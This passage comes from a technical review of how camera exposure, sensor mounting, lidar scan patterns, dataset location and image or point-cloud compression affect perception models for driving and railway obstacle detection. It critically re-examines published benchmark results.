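Choosing photographs by model confidence could be dangerous in an obstacle detector. Suppose the detector reports a person with 70% confidence in a well-exposed photograph, and a clear track with 95% confidence in one too dark to show the person. Lens would keep the dark photograph. The two benchmarks could not reveal this problem, because every picture belonged to one of the 200 classes and there was no "clear track" answer. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that models can be overconfident.

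### The same test in another rig

In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (November 2026) checked whether Lens would still beat automatic exposure if someone else built the test. They reprinted 20 of the pictures in ImageNet-ES-Diverse and photographed them with a different camera under five light intensities, using the same 27 manual settings. They did this in four set-ups, which varied in print size and zoom. They also photographed scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog under three lighting arrangements.

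The table gives average accuracy in per cent over 12 model configurations. The last two columns use hindsight.

| Set-up | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best single setting | Best setting for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark, same 20 pictures | 28.4 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 74.6 |
| Small print, 28 mm lens | 53.9 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 79.2 |
| Small print, 70 mm lens | 60.9 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 81.3 |
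| Large print, 28 mm lens | 86.3 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 94.7 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 | 87.3 | 95.8 |
| Real objects | 62.5 | 51.4 | 54.9 | 97.9 |

On the released images, Lens beat automatic exposure by more than 20 percentage points. In the four new set-ups, automatic exposure was ahead by 0.6 to 1.6 points. Twenty prints are too few to show that automatic exposure is better, but Lens's large advantage disappeared. The choice of pictures cannot explain this, because the same 20 produced the advantage in the original rig.

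The result for real objects is weaker evidence because four objects under three lighting arrangements give only 12 cases per model. The 11-point lead for automatic exposure therefore amounts to little more than one case.

Lens scored higher in every new set-up than on the released benchmark, but automatic exposure improved much more. The original comparison therefore seems to have measured both how well Lens worked and how badly automatic exposure worked in one particular rig. Yuan and colleagues offer four possible reasons: blurrier prints, different lighting, a different camera and lens, or exposure metering that responded to the surroundings of the print.

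Metering is a plausible cause because the camera sets the exposure for the whole frame, while the classifier receives only a small crop. With the small prints and the 28 mm lens, the crop covered about 0.3% of the frame, and much of the rest was white page. Exposing for the page can leave the printed picture too dark. But automatic exposure performed about as well as Lens in that set-up, so a small print on a white page cannot be the whole explanation. Yuan and colleagues could not separate the four causes without the original uncropped photographs.

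Print size had a larger effect than the choice of exposure method. Most of the small prints were about 2 cm wide, and the large ones were 13 cm. With the same camera, lens and pictures, the larger prints raised accuracy under automatic exposure by 32 points, while Lens gained 21 points on the released images.

A test rig adds its own provenance effects to the data. The test record should therefore include the print size, the focal length, the metering mode and the share of the frame that the model receives, along with the exposure settings. Before relying on a comparison between methods, an assessor should ask for it to be repeated in a second rig, preferably with real objects, because a method that performs better in only one rig may owe its advantage to that rig.

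Choosing the best setting for each image still raised accuracy by 8 to 25 points over automatic exposure in the four new print set-ups, so a better controller than Lens might improve accuracy considerably. This estimate is optimistic because it counts a picture as recognised if the model gets any one of 27 photographs right. Random guessing among 200 classes would succeed at least once for about 13% of pictures.

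The problem is far worse with the real objects, which were tested at 288 settings. The model chose among 1,000 classes, and any of 118 dog breeds and types counted as correct for the dog. Independent random guesses would score about 88% on average by this measure, so the reported 97.9% is weak evidence of how much exposure control could help.

### Tests for driving and robots

Prints and tabletop objects stand still, so these tests leave out motion blur. *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* (Lin, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) simulated both blur and noise, and tested YOLOv5m, a common object detector, on stop signs of three sizes. The detector found a sign 100 pixels wide at an exposure of 1 ms, but needed 5 ms for one 32 pixels wide.

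When the signs moved across the image at 200 pixels per second, the longest exposure that still worked well fell from 84 to 78 ms for the large sign and from 75 to 20 ms for the small one. In 20 ms the small sign moves 4 pixels, an eighth of its width. (The paper reports a movement of more than 60 pixels in 30 ms, but at 200 pixels per second it would be 6.) A distant person on a railway line also appears small in the image, so the exposure may have to stay within a similarly narrow range.

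*On the Relation between Optical Aperture and Automotive Object Detection* (2025) compared four apertures at several gain levels and found that precision depended only weakly on noise until the noise reached a critical threshold. *PaniCar* (2025) found that a detector's confidence in identifying a car with flashing emergency lights became less stable at slower shutter speeds.

Researchers testing a moving robot cannot easily hold the scene fixed, because the light changes between runs. To get around this, Gamache, Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field*, carried a camera that cycled through six exposure times along forest and campus routes. Software then adjusted the nearest suitable photograph to imitate any exposure in between. They could then replay 59 routes with eight exposure methods and compare how well a navigation program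 tracked the camera's position.

They conclude that classical automatic exposure, which aims for medium average brightness, performed best overall, but the results are mixed. A controller trained by reinforcement learning had slightly lower position error (18.4% against 18.8%). With a fixed exposure, chosen once at the start of each route, the system completed 40 of the 59 routes without losing its position, compared with 31 for classical automatic exposure and 27 for the trained controller.

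Failures often followed abrupt changes in exposure, because the program could no longer match features with those from earlier images. A controller that picks the best setting for each image separately, as Lens does, could therefore harm a system that tracks objects from frame to frame. The trained controller had also learned from another team's dataset, which Gamache and colleagues suspect made it less robust in the forest.

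Automatic exposure can also mask a change in lighting in the images a model receives. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance*, trained four models to control a robot arm that put a ball in a basket, then cut the room light from about 520 to 45 lux. The arm succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts in normal light and 19 of 40 in low light. With so few attempts, the true change in success rate could be anywhere from a fall of 23 percentage points to a rise of 19.

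The images darkened far less than the room did. Their average brightness dropped by 19% for the camera on the arm's wrist and by just 3% for the one in front, probably because automatic exposure made up for most of the lost light. The result therefore does not show that the models can cope with dark images. Even in normal light, at about the level used for training, the front camera's colours were 47% more saturated than in the training recordings, so matching the room light did not guarantee matching images.

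Cowling recommends logging camera settings, comparing image statistics with those of the training data, and locking the exposure when testing how well the model itself tolerates changes in lighting. An assessor of a train's detector would also need tests with automatic exposure, because the images the detector receives will depend on both the camera and its exposure controller.

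## Tests with a different camera, mounting or lidar

The laboratory tests mostly kept one camera in place and changed its settings or the light. To measure the effect of replacing or moving a sensor, researchers use a crossed design. They train one copy of a detector on data from sensor A and another on data from sensor B, then test each copy on data from both sensors.

The table shows mAP from such a test of PETR, which uses camera images to draw three-dimensional boxes around objects. The two camera set-ups imitate those of a sport utility vehicle (SUV) and a subcompact car.

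| Training images | Tested on SUV images | Tested on subcompact images |
|---|---|---|
| SUV | 46.8 | 14.9 |
| Subcompact | 10.2 | 43.6 |

On the subcompact, the SUV's detector scores 28.7 points lower than one trained for the subcompact (43.6 − 14.9, right-hand column). This is the loss a developer needs to know before moving the SUV's detector to the subcompact. The top row compares the SUV's detector on the two vehicles and gives a loss of 31.9 points, but that figure also includes the effect of the subcompact's lower cameras, which capture less of the road whatever the training data.

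### The same cameras on another car

These results come from *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025). The team drove a virtual vehicle through CARLA, a driving simulator, and recorded every scene with two sets of six cameras at once. The subcompact set was 50 cm lower than the other, its front and rear cameras were 90 cm closer together, and its left and right cameras were 20 cm closer together. The cameras, weather and traffic were identical, so only the mounting could cause a difference. The team used 700 scenes for training and 150 from other simulated towns for testing.

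The table gives mAP on the subcompact's images for all six detectors. The last column shows an attempted remedy.

| Detector | Trained on subcompact | Trained on SUV | Trained on re-rendered SUV images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
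| Average | 50.3 | 31.8 | 42.5 |

Across both directions, average mAP fell from about 52 to 32, a relative loss of 38%. The paper reports this drop as "19.6% mAP", by which it means percentage points. The two BEVFormer versions were the most robust, losing 7.2 points on average, or about 12% of their score.

BEVFormer divides the ground around the car into a fixed grid and uses each camera's known position to find the pixels that show each cell. If a camera moves, the calculation changes too. Embacher and colleagues think that this makes BEVFormer robust, and that PETR and StreamPETR overfit to the training cameras when they adjust their estimates of object positions. But DETR3D also uses known camera positions, and it lost 18 points. The study compared complete detectors, so it cannot show which part of the design matters.

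Part of the loss came from the detectors putting objects in the wrong place. For the objects they found in the subcompact's images, the average position error rose from 0.60 m to 0.94 m. The scoring method counts a detection as wrong if its centre is too far from the object's, so the fall in mAP combines missed objects with badly placed ones. An assessor should ask for separate figures for each, since a train may still brake for a person whom the detector places a metre too far away.

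### Re-rendering old recordings

Embacher and colleagues then tried to turn the SUV recordings into images that the subcompact's cameras could have taken:

1. A neural network learns a three-dimensional model of each scene from all its images.
2. The network renders the scene from the original camera positions, to check the quality.
3. It renders the scene again from the new positions, and the detector trains on those images.

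Re-rendering recovered 10.7 of the 18.5 points lost on the subcompact, but the gains varied widely between models. StreamPETR gained 27.5 points and BEVDet only 0.1.

A control experiment suggests that BEVDet gained so little because re-rendering corrected the viewpoint but introduced a new difference between the training and test images. When the team trained BEVDet on images re-rendered from the SUV's original camera positions and tested it on ordinary SUV images, it scored 24.6 instead of 44.2. The viewpoint had not changed, so the loss must have come from the rendering. When both the training and test images were rendered for the subcompact, BEVDet scored 38.4.

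Building the model took about an hour and a half per scene, or more than 1,000 hours of computing for 700 scenes. The method also needs labelled boxes around moving objects. The team tested it only from higher cameras to lower ones, which is probably the easier direction. A high camera can see over a parked car, but software that starts from a low camera's images may have to generate what the car hid. The team also did not test the method on real recordings from a new vehicle, which may have different lenses and image processing as well.

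Similar methods exist for lidar. *Into the LidarVerse* (2026) presents a model that generates lidar data across sensors, but it handles only a single spinning lidar and relies on annotated positions for moving objects.

### Vehicle sensors against roadside sensors

A camera on a lamp post looks down on traffic from much higher than a car's camera does. *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hallyburton, Hunt and Pajic, 2026) also used CARLA and compared detectors for vehicle-mounted and fixed roadside sensors. The table gives the camera detector's average precision for each class, where 1 is perfect.

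| Trained on | Tested on | Car | Truck | Bicycle | Motorcycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | Vehicle | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Roadside | Roadside | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vehicle | Roadside | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the same three tests, the lidar detector scored 1.00 for every class, except for 0.65 for cars when the team trained and tested it on the vehicle. The vehicle's lidar detector scored no lower at the roadside, where its camera detector failed completely. Hallyburton and colleagues explain that lidar measures three-dimensional shape, which changes less than an image does when the sensor moves.

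The explanation is plausible, but these numbers are weak evidence for it. So many perfect scores suggest a very small or very easy test set, and the paper does not give its size. The motorcycle result cannot show an effect of viewpoint, because the camera detector scored zero on motorcycles even from the vehicle. The lidar detector found cars better at the roadside than in the setting it was trained for, so the roadside test was probably easier. The paper does not report the fourth combination, training at the roadside and testing on the vehicle.

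*Cross-view Domain Generalization via Geometric Consistency for LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2026) compares six datasets from aircraft, drones and vehicles and finds that viewpoint has a critical effect, which contradicts the idea that lidar is immune to viewpoint changes. The datasets also differ in place and equipment, so viewpoint may not account for the whole effect.

### Lidars with different beams and scan patterns

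A spinning lidar sends out a stack of laser beams, each tracing a ring around the vehicle. With 64 beams spread evenly over 26.9 degrees, neighbouring rings are about 37 cm apart at 50 m, and four or five of them hit a standing adult. With 16 beams over 30 degrees, the rings are 1.75 m apart at the same distance, so at most one hits the same person. A solid-state lidar has no spinning head and covers the scene in a different pattern.

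*LiDAR-CS Dataset* (Fang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used a simulator to record the same scenes with six lidar set-ups, all at a height of 2 m. The table gives mAP for one detector, CenterPoint, on four of them.

| Trained on | Tested on 64 beams | Tested on 40 beams | Tested on 32 beams | Tested on 16 beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 78.0 | 76.9 | 41.9 | 27.7 |
| 40 beams | 77.5 | 77.2 | 42.1 | 29.3 |
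| 32 beams | 51.2 | 55.1 | 56.9 | 43.8 |
| 16 beams | 17.4 | 26.1 | 48.7 | 47.6 |

Beam count alone does not reliably predict whether two lidars are interchangeable. The detectors trained on 40 and 64 beams performed almost identically, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the beams' similar vertical angles. But on the 32-beam lidar, the 64-beam detector scored 15 points lower than a detector trained for it.

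The paper also concludes that detectors trained on a low-resolution lidar do about as well on a high-resolution one. It compares the 32-beam detector's score on 32 beams (56.9) with its score on 64 beams (51.2). But a detector trained for the 64-beam lidar scores 78.0 on that sensor, 27 points more than the 32-beam detector and 61 points more than the 16-beam detector.

Removing scan lines from the training data worked nearly as well as training on data from the target lidar. When Fang and colleagues reduced the 64-beam training data to match the 32-beam lidar, the score of another detector, PV-RCNN, rose from 39.9 to 52.3. Training on the 32-beam lidar's own data gave 53.5. For the 16-beam lidar, the same method raised the score from 27.5 to 44.9, compared with 46.3 for matched training. This agrees with the theory that data from a sensor that records more can be reduced to resemble data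 from one that records less.

Lidars also report intensity, the strength of each reflection. This value depends on the surface, but also on the laser, the detector and the manufacturer's calibration, so two lidars can report different values for the same wall. *GBlobs* (2025), which proposes a way to describe local shapes in lidar data, notes that researchers commonly leave intensity out when a model has to work on unfamiliar data. Leaving it out removes one source of sensor dependence, but also removes information that could help identify a reflective sign or vest.

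### Phones photographing the same scene

Two phones that photograph the same scene can differ in lens, image processing and compression, so one model may classify their photographs differently.

Overall accuracy can hide differences in a classifier's answers between cameras. If two phones photograph the same scenes and the classifier is wrong on 10% of the photographs from each, its answers could still differ on up to 20% of the scenes, because the errors may occur on different scenes. A safety test after a camera change should therefore compare the answers for each scene as well as overall accuracy.

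### When the local cars matter more than the sensor

Models trained on one public driving dataset often perform much worse on another, but the datasets usually differ in location as well as sensors. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) showed how misleading these losses can be as evidence of sensor dependence. The team trained lidar detectors on KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe, and tested them on Waymo's dataset from three American locations. For unobstructed cars within 30 m, a KITTI detector scored 11.9, compared with 85.3 for one trained on Waymo.

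The average car was 3.89 m long in KITTI and 4.80 m in Waymo, and the American cars were also wider and taller. The test counted a detection as correct only if the predicted and true boxes had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.7. An average KITTI box placed inside an average Waymo box has an IoU of 0.53. A detector could therefore find every American car and still fail the test because its boxes were the size of German cars.

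Wang and colleagues checked this by giving each detected car its true size while leaving its position and direction unchanged. This raised the score from 11.9 to 77.1, closing 89% of the gap. This correction is impossible on the road, where nobody knows each car's true size. Adjusting the training data to the average size of American cars was more realistic and raised the score to 53.3.

In tests on KITTI with a looser IoU threshold, detectors trained on the other datasets performed about as well as those trained on KITTI. Most of their apparent failures were therefore inaccurate boxes, which are usually less dangerous than missed cars. *CornerPoint3D* (2025) explains that detectors have to estimate an object's centre, and that the estimate becomes inaccurate when the average object size changes. It proposes predicting the nearest corner instead.

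Sensor differences may still matter, because the main detector in the study resamples every scene to the same number of points, which removes part of the difference between lidars. A second detector without this step often lost more accuracy, and adding the step improved its transfer from Waymo to other datasets. Pedestrian sizes also varied less between datasets than car sizes, so a size correction would probably help less with pedestrians.

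Car size also cannot explain losses in segmentation, where a model labels each lidar point and draws no boxes. In *Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (Rist, Triess and colleagues, 2026), a model trained on KITTI had an average IoU over ten classes of 36.3 on Waymo, compared with 74.7 for one trained on Waymo. However, Rist and colleagues doubt that the scan pattern is the specific cause of the problems with KITTI. They point to its quieter roads and the limited variety of its test scenes, but have not yet tested that explanation.

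### How to separate the sensor from the scene

One way to isolate the effect of the sensor is to record the same scenes with two sensors at once, or to simulate the scenes for both. To isolate the effect of the place, researchers can keep the sensor and change the city. Fang and colleagues report that the Waymo dataset's makers found marked losses in performance between cities this way. A full study would use two sensors in each of two places, producing four datasets. Training a detector on one dataset and testing it on all four would show the effect of the sensor, the place, and both together. Researchers would need to compare each score with that of a detector trained for the same test set, and use the same labelling rules throughout.

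Correcting one difference at a time can also reveal part of the cause, because each correction helps only with the difference it addresses. When Fang and colleagues applied the adjustment for average car size to their simulated lidars, it gained nothing because the cars were identical in every dataset. Matching the scan lines gained 12 to 17 points. In the transfer from Germany to America, the same size adjustment gained more than 40 points.

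Real recordings from two sensors at once are rarer than simulations, but PandaSet, a driving dataset, has synchronised scans from a spinning lidar and a front-facing solid-state one. In *3DLabelProp*, Sanchez, Deschaud and Goulette (2025) took a segmentation model trained on KITTI scenes and tested it on both lidars. It scored 44.2 on the spinning lidar and 22.2 on the solid-state one. Both recorded the same traffic, although the front-facing lidar covers less of it. Without a model trained for each sensor, the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the training data and how much from the solid-state scans being harder to segment.

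### Sensor-independent representations

Reichert and colleagues proposed converting data from any set of sensors into one common form before the perception model uses it. Their paper included no experiment, and they considered it infeasible to record identical drives with many sensor set-ups. BEVFormer's ground grid is a partial version of such a form for cameras.

Sanchez and colleagues merged successive lidar scans into a denser point cloud, so that the pattern of any single scan matters less. When they used merged scans for both training and testing, their model's score on the solid-state lidar rose from 22.2 to 61.7. For a second model, the score gap between PandaSet's two lidars shrank from 11.6 points to 2.8. But merging reduced the first model's score on Waymo from 33.1 to 25.6, and it takes more processing time, which a moving vehicle may not have.

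Rist and colleagues avoided the extra processing by giving the model ordinary scans and using merged scans only as the correct answers in training. This improved transfer between Waymo and nuScenes, another driving dataset, by about 7 points in each direction, but slightly worsened transfer to and from KITTI. *LightLoc++* (2026), which uses lidar to work out a vehicle's position, trained a network to respond consistently to several lidars recording the same place. This improved its results on unfamiliar lidars, especially a sparse 16-beam one.

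A common representation reduces sensor dependence for some pairs of datasets but not others, so developers cannot assume it will work with a new sensor without testing it.

### Training on many sensors

Rist and colleagues also trained their ordinary segmentation model on combinations of datasets.

| Tested on | Best other dataset | Both other datasets | All three datasets | Its own dataset only |
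|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 49.2 | 52.0 | 63.6 | 61.1 |
| nuScenes | 43.4 | 52.7 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Waymo | 45.0 | 50.6 | 68.9 | 74.7 |

A model trained on both of the other datasets did better than one trained on either alone, but it scored 9 to 24 points lower than a model trained on the test dataset's own recordings. Adding those recordings to the training data helped far more. On nuScenes and Waymo, however, the model trained on all three datasets was still worse than one trained only on the dataset being tested. Rist and colleagues conclude that simply pooling data does not solve the problem.

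Pooling worked better when the recordings had more in common. Engineers at TIER IV, a Japanese self-driving software company, combined lidar data from a robotic taxi and a robotic bus (Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita, 2025, *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*). Both vehicles drove in the same region, and the labelling rules were identical. The taxi had a 128-beam lidar on its roof and smaller ones around it, while the bus had several 40-beam and 64-beam lidars at its front, rear and corners. Training on both datasets raised mAP from 58.6 to 63.3 on the taxi and from 62.0 to 64.5 on the bus.

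### A small amount of new data

Labelled data from the new sensor gave the most dependable improvement. On the bus, a detector trained only on the full bus training set scored 62.0, while the taxi's detector scored 53.1. Fine-tuning the taxi's detector on a tenth of the bus training data raised its score to 61.8, and fine-tuning it on all of the data raised it to 64.6.

Wang and colleagues used even less labelled data, and ten Waymo scenes raised their KITTI-trained detector's score on Waymo from 11.9 to 70.9. Those scenes corrected for differences in the local cars as well as the lidar, so the gain does not measure adaptation to the sensor alone. On nuScenes, ten scenes raised the score only from 13.3 to 21.7, although even a detector trained on nuScenes reached only 38.1.

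The effect of fine-tuning depends on the labels. Tanaka and colleagues also fine-tuned the taxi's detector on unlabelled bus recordings, using a larger model's predictions as labels. The detector's mAP fell from 53.1 to 52.0, and its score for pedestrians fell from 65.0 to 58.6.

Even with correct labels, mAP can rise without any improvement in detecting pedestrians, the most vulnerable road users. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the bus data nearly doubled the score for detecting buses, from 36.4 to 70.9, but the score for pedestrians fell slightly, from 65.0 to 64.5. On the taxi, the best combination of pooling and fine-tuning raised mAP by 6.1 points but lowered the pedestrian score by 2.6. An assessor who saw only the mAP would approve the new detector even though it had become worse at detecting pedestrians.

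## Tests of compressed images in training and in use

Researchers test the effect of compression by storing the same images at several quality settings and running a model on each version. Developers need the results because they can rarely keep or transmit everything their sensors record. Zhang, Sleder and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Impact of Data Compression on Downstream AI Tasks* that a single 32-beam lidar produces about 44 megabits per second. In their measurements, 5G upload speeds were below 40 megabits per second 90% of the time.

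### How JPEG discards detail

Gandor and Nalepa (2022), in *First Gradually, Then Suddenly*, explain how JPEG treats each block of 8 by 8 pixels:

1. The encoder converts the 64 pixel values into 64 frequency coefficients. One gives the block's average brightness, and the others give the strength of patterns that range from broad gradients to fine stripes.
2. It divides each coefficient by a step size from a table.
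3. It rounds the result to a whole number and stores it.
4. The decoder multiplies the stored number by the step size and rebuilds the block.

The rounding discards the detail. With a step of 10, a coefficient of 13 becomes 1.3 and rounds to 1, which the decoder restores as 10. With a step of 40, it becomes 0.325 and rounds to 0, so the pattern is lost. Any coefficient smaller than half its step also rounds to 0. The quality setting, from 1 to 100, controls the step sizes. At quality 1, every step is 255. Even quality 100 loses a little detail, because the encoder still rounds to whole numbers.

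Compression degrades thin and faint objects most. Suppose a pole one pixel wide runs down a block and is 20 grey levels brighter than its background. The block's largest coefficient, apart from the average, is about 28. If the edge of a large object with the same contrast runs down the middle of the block instead, the largest coefficient is about 72. A quantization step of 60 for every coefficient rounds the pole's coefficients to zero, which erases it, but preserves the edge.

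On a railway, distant people, signal posts and fallen branches are more like the pole than the edge. With the wide lens used for RailGoerl24, a person 70 m away is about seven pixels wide, narrower than one JPEG block. Many JPEG files also store colour at half the resolution in each direction, so a signal lamp two pixels wide may have only one colour sample.

### Video and lidar codecs

JPEG2000 replaces the separate blocks with wavelets, patterns of different sizes, and tends to blur an image instead of breaking it into squares. Video codecs such as H.264, H.265 and VVC do use blocks, but they usually also predict each frame from others and store only the differences, which can leave parts of earlier frames visible in later ones. *SEG-JPEG* (2026), a study of remote driving, shows this happening with a moving pedestrian in H.264 video at 500 kilobits per second. In video quality settings,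 unlike JPEG's, a higher number means stronger compression.

Lidar codecs round the positions of points. For a point cloud 400 m across, 8 bits per axis gives 256 possible positions along each axis, about 1.6 m apart. With 11 bits, they are about 20 cm apart. Points that round to the same position merge, so at 8 bits a person may be reduced to one or two points.

### Four combinations of training and use

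Katakol, Elbarashy and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed Learning and Inference with Compressed Images*, distinguished four cases.

| Training images | Images in use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Most laboratory benchmarks |
| Compressed | Clean | A car's recordings go to a compressed archive, but its model reads the camera directly |
| Clean | Compressed | A car sends compressed video to a remote computer |
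| Compressed | Compressed | The developer compresses the training images to match the video |

Compression can do two kinds of harm. It can remove information, such as the characters on a number plate, which no amount of training will let a model read. It can also create a mismatch between the images used in training and those seen in use, which retraining can correct. For example, strong compression turns trees into smooth green areas, and a model that learned from such images may fail to recognise trees with visible leaves.

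Katakol and colleagues define the lost information as

S = I(X, Y) − I(X̂, Y)

where X is the original image, X̂ the compressed one and Y the correct answer, and I measures how much an image reveals about the answer. S is never negative, because processing an image cannot add information about the scene. The loss matters more in use than in training. If one training image has lost a pedestrian, others can still teach the model what pedestrians look like, but in use the model has to judge the image it receives.

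### Better fidelity, worse segmentation

In *GAN- vs. JPEG2000 Image Compression for Distributed Automotive Perception* (2019), Löhdefink, Bär and colleagues tested all four cases on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. Their codec was based on a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. This training rewards realistic texture as well as exact pixel values. The codec used 0.0625 bits per pixel, 1/384 as many as an uncompressed colour image.

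The table gives the IoU for labelling every pixel, averaged over classes, in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on clean images | Tested on compressed images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 77.6 | 48.1 |
| Compressed images | 66.4 | 63.7 |
| Clean, then compressed | 71.7 | 64.7 |
| A mixture | 74.0 | 63.4 |

Compressing the test images lowered the ordinary model's score by 29.5 points. The best retraining recovered 16.6 of them, so more than half of the loss came from the mismatch between training and test images. The other 12.9 points are an upper estimate of the effect of lost information, since better training might recover more. The retrained model scored 5.9 points lower than the ordinary model on clean images. Training on the mixture reduced that drop to 3.6 points and did almost as well on compressed images.

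The team then compared the GAN with JPEG2000 on separate test images. JPEG2000 reproduced the pixels much more faithfully, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 34.0 decibels against 27.7. But a model trained on clean images scored higher on the GAN's images (50.4) than on the JPEG2000 images (46.0). After fine-tuning on images from each codec, it scored higher on JPEG2000 (65.0) than on the GAN (63.0). The GAN's images were apparently easier for a model that had not been trained on compressed images, but they did not contain more useful information. In the paper's sample images, traffic signs were also harder to recognise after GAN compression.

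Fine-tuning helped less when the fine-tuning and test images were compressed with different codecs. On JPEG2000 images, the model scored 46.0 without fine-tuning, 57.6 after fine-tuning on the GAN's images, and 65.0 after fine-tuning on JPEG2000 images. The provenance record should therefore name the codec as well as the bit rate.

### How far retraining restores performance

In *On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression*, Poyser, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2020) tested networks for five tasks on compressed images, then retrained them on images compressed to the same degree. The table shows three of the tasks, each scored from 0 to 1, with the original model's score first and the retrained model's second.

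| JPEG quality | Detecting objects (mAP) | Locating body joints (mAP) | Labelling street scenes (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.703 | 0.711 | 0.454 |
| 75 | 0.686 / 0.694 | 0.689 / 0.708 | 0.448 / 0.446 |
| 50 | 0.666 / 0.692 | 0.655 / 0.678 | 0.438 / 0.431 |
| 15 | 0.545 / 0.647 | 0.413 / 0.654 | 0.338 / 0.420 |
| 10 | 0.442 / 0.627 | 0.323 / 0.597 | 0.304 / 0.405 |
| 5 | 0.187 / 0.559 | 0.098 / 0.454 | 0.265 / 0.374 |

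At quality 15 and below, retraining recovered between 58% and 81% of the lost score, though the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 78.4%. At the milder settings there was little lost score to recover, and retraining slightly lowered the score for street scenes.

The paper reports that performance falls sharply below quality 15, but at quality 15 the original detector had already lost 22% of its score and the joint locator 42%. The team tested no quality settings between 15 and 50, so a developer cannot tell from these results where the decline becomes serious.

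In Poyser and colleagues' tests on street scenes, the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 91% to 78% at quality 5, and the average IoU fell by 42%. They also describe this effect as minimal, based on the pixel share. But road, buildings and sky fill most of a street image, so a model can label most pixels correctly and still do badly on people and poles.

Retraining failed in a test on video. The program tested recognised human actions by combining one network for still frames with another for motion. When the H.264 compression setting rose from 23 to 25, the still-frame network's accuracy barely changed, but the motion network's fell from 70% to 45%. Such a small change in the setting seems unlikely to have caused such a large drop, and the researchers may have processed the baseline video differently. At a setting of 40, retraining reduced the motion network's accuracy from 39%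 to 9%. Good results on single compressed frames are therefore weak evidence that a system that relies on movement will tolerate compression.

Fischer, Blum and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Deep Neural Object Detection and Segmentation for Automotive Driving Scenario*, tested VVC, then a new video codec, on Cityscapes. They compressed each frame separately at six settings and trained two detectors on clean and compressed images. Over the four milder settings, fine-tuning on compressed images raised average precision by about 3.6 points. A detector trained this way needed 43% to 48% less data to match the ordinary one. Training on JPEG2000 images instead raised precision by 2.0 to 2.4 points, so exposure to one codec again partly helped with another.

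In one example with strong compression, the ordinary detector missed small objects that a detector trained with compressed images still found, so some of the small objects a detector misses are still present in the image. But the main score weights each class by how often it appears, so rare road users have little effect on the reported gain.

### When only the archive is compressed

Katakol and colleagues trained models on compressed Cityscapes images and tested them on clean ones. They scored small objects (people, riders, motorcycles, bicycles, poles, traffic lights and signs) separately from large ones. The table shows results for a learned codec at 0.042 bits per pixel, about 1/215 of the PNG bitrate.

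| Training images | Images in use | Small objects | Large objects | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 72.0 | 81.9 | 78.2 |
| Compressed | Clean | 63.7 | 73.0 | 69.6 |
| Compressed | Compressed | 57.6 | 74.2 | 68.1 |
| Restored | Clean | 66.2 | 79.1 | 74.3 |

Compressing the camera's images on the vehicle as well makes them match the archive. In testing, this raised the score for large objects by 1.3 points but lowered the score for small objects by 6.1. The average fell by only 1.5 points. On drone photographs, where a typical object fills much of the image, compressing both the training and test images worked better than compressing the training images alone.

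A single rare class can also make the average misleading. When the team raised the bit rate from 0.061 to 0.089, most classes improved, but the overall score fell slightly. The score for trains dropped from 65 to 43, which alone took 1.2 points off the average of 19 classes. The train score rose to 75 at the next bit rate, so the drop was probably due to chance.

The last row of the table shows the results when the team trained a GAN to restore the compressed images before training the model on them. Restoration raised the overall score by 1.4 to 4.8 points with the learned codec. With BPG, a conventional codec, the gain fell from 3.0 points at the lowest bit rate to zero at the highest. Restoration methods that aimed for pixel accuracy produced a higher PSNR but a lower segmentation score than the GAN.

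The GAN fills in plausible texture, such as leaves, but it cannot recover a number plate lost in compression and may generate false digits. Restored images, like other converted images, are therefore more acceptable for training than as test evidence.

Keeping some clean originals worked better than restoration at a moderate bit rate. The model scored 71.9 when trained on 373 clean images alone, an eighth of the training set, and 72.5 when trained on compressed images alone, at 0.089 bits per pixel. Training on both, with extra weight on the clean images, gave 77.1, close to the 78.2 for an entirely clean set.

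### Recent tests on driving data

In *Teleoperated Driving*, Bragato, Neri and colleagues (2025) compressed simulated lidar scans with the G-PCC and Draco codecs. The table gives the average precision of one detector, SECOND, for each class.

| Compression | Size per scan | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,066 KB | 90.6 | 56.6 | 31.9 |
| Draco, 11 bits | 37.6 KB | 90.5 | 53.9 | 31.7 |
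| G-PCC, mildest | 33.4 KB | 90.5 | 55.4 | 32.0 |
| Draco, 9 bits | 15.4 KB | 80.6 | 15.6 | 25.8 |
| G-PCC, strongest | 1.9 KB | 87.6 | 25.7 | 29.0 |

With the strongest G-PCC setting, the detector kept 97% of its score for cars but only 45% for pedestrians. The average across the three classes fell by about a fifth, which understates the loss for pedestrians.

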